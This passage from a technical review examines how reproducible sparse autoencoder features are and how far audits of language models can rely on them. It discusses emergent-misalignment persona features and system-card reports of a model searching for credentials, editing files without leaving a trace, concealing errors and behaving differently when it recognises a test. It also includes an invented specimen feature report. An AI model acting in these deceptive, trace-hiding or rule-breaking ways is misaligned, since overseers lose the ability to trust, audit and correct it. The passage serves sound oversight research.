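Steering succeeded about twice as often with the penalty, but that rate leaves out the 115 features without a valid explanation. If all of those count as failures, the rate falls to 72 of 900, or 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% is no longer statistically significant. This count is harsh, since nobody steered with those features, but it is relevant to an engineer who picks live features at random. The comparison also doesn't show that shared features steer better than unshared ones, because the study did not report their success rates separately.

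The penalty clearly reduces the dictionary's freedom to vary by removing features. Comparing the surviving features with those of a smaller ordinary SAE, on both steering and held-out reconstruction, would show whether the penalty has any other effect.

### Setting how often features fire

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control each feature's firing frequency directly. Their method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the features into groups, each with a target frequency. By default, there are ten groups, with targets from 10% of inputs down to 0.1%. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce reconstruction error, but a separate rule sets the bias b, the constant that makes a feature easier or harder to activate. Every 50 steps, the rule compares a feature's recent firing frequency f with its target p:

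if f > p, then b ← max(b − γ₋r, −1)

if f < 0.000001, then b ← min(b + γ₊r̄, 0)

Here r is the feature's largest recent pre-activation value, with a minimum of zero, and r̄ is the average of r over the group's live features. The constants γ₋ and γ₊ set the step sizes. Features that fire too often become harder to activate, and those that rarely fire become easier.

Chen and colleagues tested a new training method on SAEs with 66,000 features, trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B. At equal sparsity, its reconstruction was about as good as with TopK and better than with a penalty on feature strengths. Across three seeds, the new method gave more repeatable features than TopK, but the penalty did better still in three of four comparisons. This is consistent with the stability of ReLU SAEs on GPT-2.

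These comparisons cover only the features with the strongest or most distinctive activations, the top 0.3% or 0.05% of the dictionary. That is about 200 or 33 of its 66,000 features, so the results provide little evidence about the rest.

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method with a single group recovers all the true features if the data follow their statistical model, in which every activation is a sparse sum of features with non-negative strengths. The runs start from different random weights, so a shared starting point does not explain their agreement. However, the targets fix in advance roughly how many features can be common or rare. Results changed little with the exact targets as long as there were at least ten groups and the highest target was large enough. Since feature frequencies depend on the text, training on a second collection with the same targets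 would be a useful further test.

### Starting from the model's own weights

An SAE can also start from vectors that the language model already contains. 菊谷, 北田 and 原 (2026), in *MLPの重みを反映したSparse Autoencoderの初期化手法の提案* (a proposal for initialising SAEs from MLP weights), point out that a layer's MLP also produces its output as a weighted sum of fixed vectors. If these vectors are the columns of U, the SAE's decoder starts as

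D = [U, −U]

The SAE needs both signs of each column of U because the MLP can give a column a negative strength and the SAE can't. In Gemma-2-2B, U has 9,216 columns, so the SAE has 18,432 features. This reasoning is approximate because it ignores what earlier layers have added to the residual stream.

菊谷 and colleagues trained the new SAEs on 500 million tokens with two seeds, which also changed the order of the data. Nearly all matched features had a cosine similarity close to 1.0. With the usual random start, many pairs were above 0.6, but others were around 0.2. The new SAEs performed about as well as ordinary ones on eight benchmark measures, including how well the language model still predicts text from the reconstructed activations.

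The two runs had identical decoders before training, so their agreement may result from the shared start. The benchmark scores can't rule this out, since frozen random decoders also score well. A better control would start both runs from the same random decoder. If those dictionaries agree just as closely, the shared start explains the agreement and the model's weights don't contribute to it. The method would still have one practical advantage over a common random seed, since anyone with the language model can reconstruct the starting point.

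## Audits and steering that rest on learned features

Most of the training methods above raise the average agreement between dictionaries, but an auditor usually relies on a few features from a single dictionary. For example, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE to look for the cause of emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model fine-tuned on bad examples from a narrow domain, such as insecure code, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

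### OpenAI's persona features

The SAE was a TopK model with 2.1 million features, 64 of them active per token. Wang and colleagues trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of text, and then searched it as follows:

1. Run the chat model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and average each feature's activity.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity rose, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep 1,000 candidates.
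3. Add each candidate's decoder vector to the original model's activations. Keep the ten features that cause the most misalignment while at most 10% of the answers become incoherent.
4. Subtract the same vectors in the misaligned models and check that misalignment falls.
5. Read the texts that activate each of the ten features most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect activates on quotations from morally dubious characters and on role-play jailbreak prompts. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. Several of the other nine features activate on sarcasm.

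In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, the change in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models. When they mixed good and bad training examples, the feature also gave early warning of misalignment, becoming more active with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

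Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models with three seeds per dataset to check whether the misalignment was repeatable. However, they describe training one SAE dictionary and report no repeat. The limitations they discuss are that the audit was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grader model could detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief. The results are good evidence that fine-tuning changes GPT-4o consistently when measured with this dictionary, but they do not show that a second dictionary would contain a toxic persona feature.

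Evidence from other models makes the general finding more credible. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar comparison to four openly available models. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates.

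Each model requires its own dictionary, so this result does not depend on the quirks of one training run. But only the features' descriptions match, and the search selects for features linked to misbehaviour, so some similarity in theme is expected. It is unknown how often any one of these features would reappear in a second dictionary for the same model.

### Features in system cards

AI companies also use learned features to assess models before release. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April, and described the work in its *System Card* (2026). According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the layers of a post-training snapshot. It then used gradients to estimate which features mattered causally. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation"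 and "avoiding suspicion".

Another summary, *Section 4a*, describes episodes in which the model broke rules, for example by searching for credentials or editing files without leaving a trace in the version history. Features associated with concealment and manipulation were active during these episodes. *Section 4a* concludes that the model was aware its actions were deceptive. The features' activity alone does not establish this, because the conclusion also assumes that their labels are right and that the model uses them as the labels suggest.

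Intervention can test part of this assumption. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic checked the model's activations for signs that it recognised a test without saying so, then studied whether suppressing those representations changed its behaviour.

By September, Anthropic was using a different tool for this kind of analysis, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an AI investigator equipped with one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built the NLA from two copies of the language model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description.

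An NLA has no dictionary to match, but two separately trained NLAs could still describe the same activation differently. Both would also start as copies of the same model, so any agreement between them could partly reflect that shared start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead check their findings with independent methods, such as other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. These checks would also help with SAE features.

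*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in November, Anthropic's analysis of internal readouts found that awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. If the tool that reads the activations has to be retrained for each model, some of the difference could come from the retraining, just as SAEs drift when retrained on an unchanged model. Retraining the tool on Mythos 5.1 and recomputing the 35% would show how much.

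### "This feature changes behaviour"

Steering adds a direction to the activations, and its effect doesn't depend on how the direction was found. One dictionary is therefore enough to test a claim about the effect of steering with a decoder vector. Anyone who has the model and the vector can run the test, even if no other SAE ever learns that vector.

The test still needs a comparison with random directions. If one random direction in a hundred caused as much misalignment as the selected features, steering with 1,000 candidates would produce about ten hits by chance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats random controls as mandatory for its own interventions and has them change the same number of dimensions. In the GPT-4o study, the selected features also reduced misalignment when subtracted from other models, which chance hits would be less likely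 to do.

A feature that changes a model's behaviour may explain only part of its misbehaviour. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal actions but did not make it less factual, while steering with a satire feature caused factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

### "This feature is the model's concept"

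If a feature reflects how the model organizes its activations, dictionaries from other training runs should tend to contain it. A single dictionary can't show whether they do, however strong the feature's effect. Repeated runs are necessary but not sufficient, because a feature can recur across runs and still be wrong or play no part in the behaviour.

Four of the ten persona features concern different kinds of sarcasm, and their decoder vectors are more similar to one another than to those of the other six. A retrained SAE might divide the same region into three features or six, and the original four might then have no close matches even though the model's representation of sarcasm was unchanged. It would therefore be useful to test whether the ten features as a group span the same directions in each run, as well as whether each feature reappears.

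Some evidence for a shared persona direction does not depend on SAEs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that, in earlier work, separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction in activation space. A high cosine similarity between that direction and the toxic persona feature would support the feature without training another dictionary. It would not show that the model itself separates "toxic persona" from "sarcastic advice" where the SAE does.

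### "No such feature exists"

The claim that a model lacks a feature is the most exposed to variation between runs. If an auditor searches a dictionary for a feature that represents deceiving users, finds none and clears the model, the model may still represent deception, because the dictionary's training run may have missed the feature.

If each new dictionary has a probability p of containing the feature, and the runs are independent, then the probability that n dictionaries all miss it is

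P(all miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With a reappearance probability of 0.3, three dictionaries all miss the feature with a probability of 0.7³ ≈ 34%.

| Reappearance probability | Missed by one dictionary | Missed by three | Dictionaries needed to bring the risk below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 73% | 29 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 34% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.1% | 2 |

An auditor does not know p for a feature that nobody has found, but can calculate how large it could still be. After n runs without the feature, the 95% upper limit is the value of p that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

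p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 28% after 9 runs and 3% after 95. (For a feature that came from one of nine dictionaries, only the other eight count as new runs, which gives the 31% mentioned earlier.)

Both formulas assume that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. Runs trained on the same text are not independent if the result is meant to hold for other text. Suppose a feature can be learned from half of all text collections, with a 60% chance per run, and never from the other half, so its overall chance is 30%. Three runs all miss it 34% of the time if each uses its own randomly chosen collection, but 53% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4³) if they share one, because every run fails when the shared collection is unsuitable.

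Even a very low upper limit would apply only to a single matching feature. The model could still represent deception with a combination of many features, as the general-text SAE did with refusal. An auditor can look for such a combination by training a simple classifier on the activations or comparing average activations on honest and deceptive answers.

A related mistake is to treat an inactive feature as proof of good behaviour. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code written by people, some of the models gave incoherent answers, some of which counted as misaligned. The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models. They think this is probably a different effect from emergent misalignment, so an auditor who monitors a feature calibrated on one kind of misbehaviour can miss another.

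An auditor could support a negative finding by fine-tuning a copy of the model to show the behaviour and checking whether the dictionary detects it. This would measure how sensitive the search is, at least for misbehaviour similar to what the copy was trained to show.

### What a repeat costs

Most of the extra compute goes into training another SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 GPT-2 dictionaries on about 96 billion tokens in total, while the single GPT-4o dictionary took 136 billion. The GPT-4o dictionary also had 128 times as many features as each GPT-2 dictionary, and every token had to pass through a far larger model.

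Matching adds little computing time to an audit of only a few features. Finding the nearest neighbours of ten persona features in a second dictionary of 2.1 million features requires only 21 million cosines, which a computer can calculate in seconds to minutes. Optimal matching of two complete dictionaries of that size would be impractical. Paulo and Belrose needed eight hours for dictionaries a sixteenth of the size, so matching these would take nearly four years if the time grows with the cube of dictionary size.

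Song and colleagues reasonably expect consistency scores for shared SAEs but not for every one-off study. Many projects benefit from a single repeat training run of a shared SAE, but a team that is only testing whether a direction steers its model does not need one. The case for exempting one-off studies is weaker for a one-off audit that clears a model for release, because that decision can depend on the absence of a feature.

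Two or three runs also provide much less information about one feature than about a whole dictionary. An average over 16,384 features can be stable after two runs. But if a single feature has a match in the only repeat, the probability that it reappears in another run could still be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. The lower limit is 37% after three repeats with a match each time, and 74% after ten. A team that can run only one repeat should therefore report the dictionary's score and the feature's cosine, without calling the feature reproducible.

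Demanding too much consistency also risks discarding rare features, a loss that Song and colleagues worry about. Some of these features represent infrequent behaviours, which audits often look for. Low agreement between runs on a feature that rarely fires may mean only that the training text contained too few examples. Adding more examples of the behaviour to every run's training text would test this explanation.

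A high consistency score could also do more harm than no score if an auditor took it as proof that an explanation is true. This is a good reason to report the score alongside tests of the feature's effect.

### A specimen report for one feature

The example below combines published recommendations. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* recommends reporting reconstruction quality, decoder matching against a null, agreement in activity on held-out data, and checks against known features or downstream effects. The breakdown by firing frequency follows Song and colleagues, the reappearance probability follows Gerasimov and colleagues, and the strict matching rule follows Paulo and Belrose. The feature, the language model and all the figures are invented.

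| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Feature** | No. 20,417, "hiding a mistake from the user" |
| **Claim** | Adding this direction makes the model conceal more errors, and the feature recurs in most runs on similar text |
| **SAE** | TopK, 65,536 features, 64 active per token; activations with 4,096 dimensions; 2 billion training tokens; 88% of variance explained on held-out text |
| **Runs** | The original and 20 new ones |
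| **What varied** | Starting weights, data order and the sample of text; every run used the same mixture of web text and conversations |
| **Matching rule** | The same feature is nearest by decoder and encoder vector, with a signed cosine of at least 0.7 for both |
| **Null** | Best decoder cosine expected by chance: 0.07 for random directions, or 0.19 with an effective dimension of 500; best match in an SAE for a randomly initialized model: 0.24 |
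| **Reappearance** | 14 of 20 runs, or 70% (95% interval: 46–88%) |
| **Sensitivity to the threshold** | 16 of 20 at a cosine of 0.6; 9 of 20 at 0.8 |
| **Dictionary as a whole** | PW-MCC 0.76; 0.68 for features that fire about as often as this one |
| **Firing frequency** | 40 per million tokens of web text; 900 per million in conversations |
| **Agreement in activity** | Median correlation of 0.78 with the 14 matches on held-out text; 0.05 with the second-best candidates |
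| **Agreement in effect** | Steering raises concealed errors from 4% to 31% of test tasks; the 14 matches raise them to 22–34%; 100 random directions of the same length, to at most 7% |
| **Runs without a match** | In 4 of the 6, a weighted sum of five features has a cosine above 0.7 with this one |
| **Other datasets** | Another collection of conversations: 4 of 5 runs (28–99%); web text alone: 1 of 5 runs (1–72%) |
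| **Not tested** | Other layers, later versions of the model, and other SAE types |

The interval matters most for someone who plans to search a new dictionary for this feature. Three new dictionaries would all miss it about 3% of the time at the estimate of 70%, and 16% of the time at the lower limit of 46%. Both figures apply only to dictionaries trained on a similar mixture of text. The five runs on web text alone are too few to estimate a miss rate, but they suggest that an auditor should not use such a dictionary to conclude that the model has no representation of hiding mistakes.
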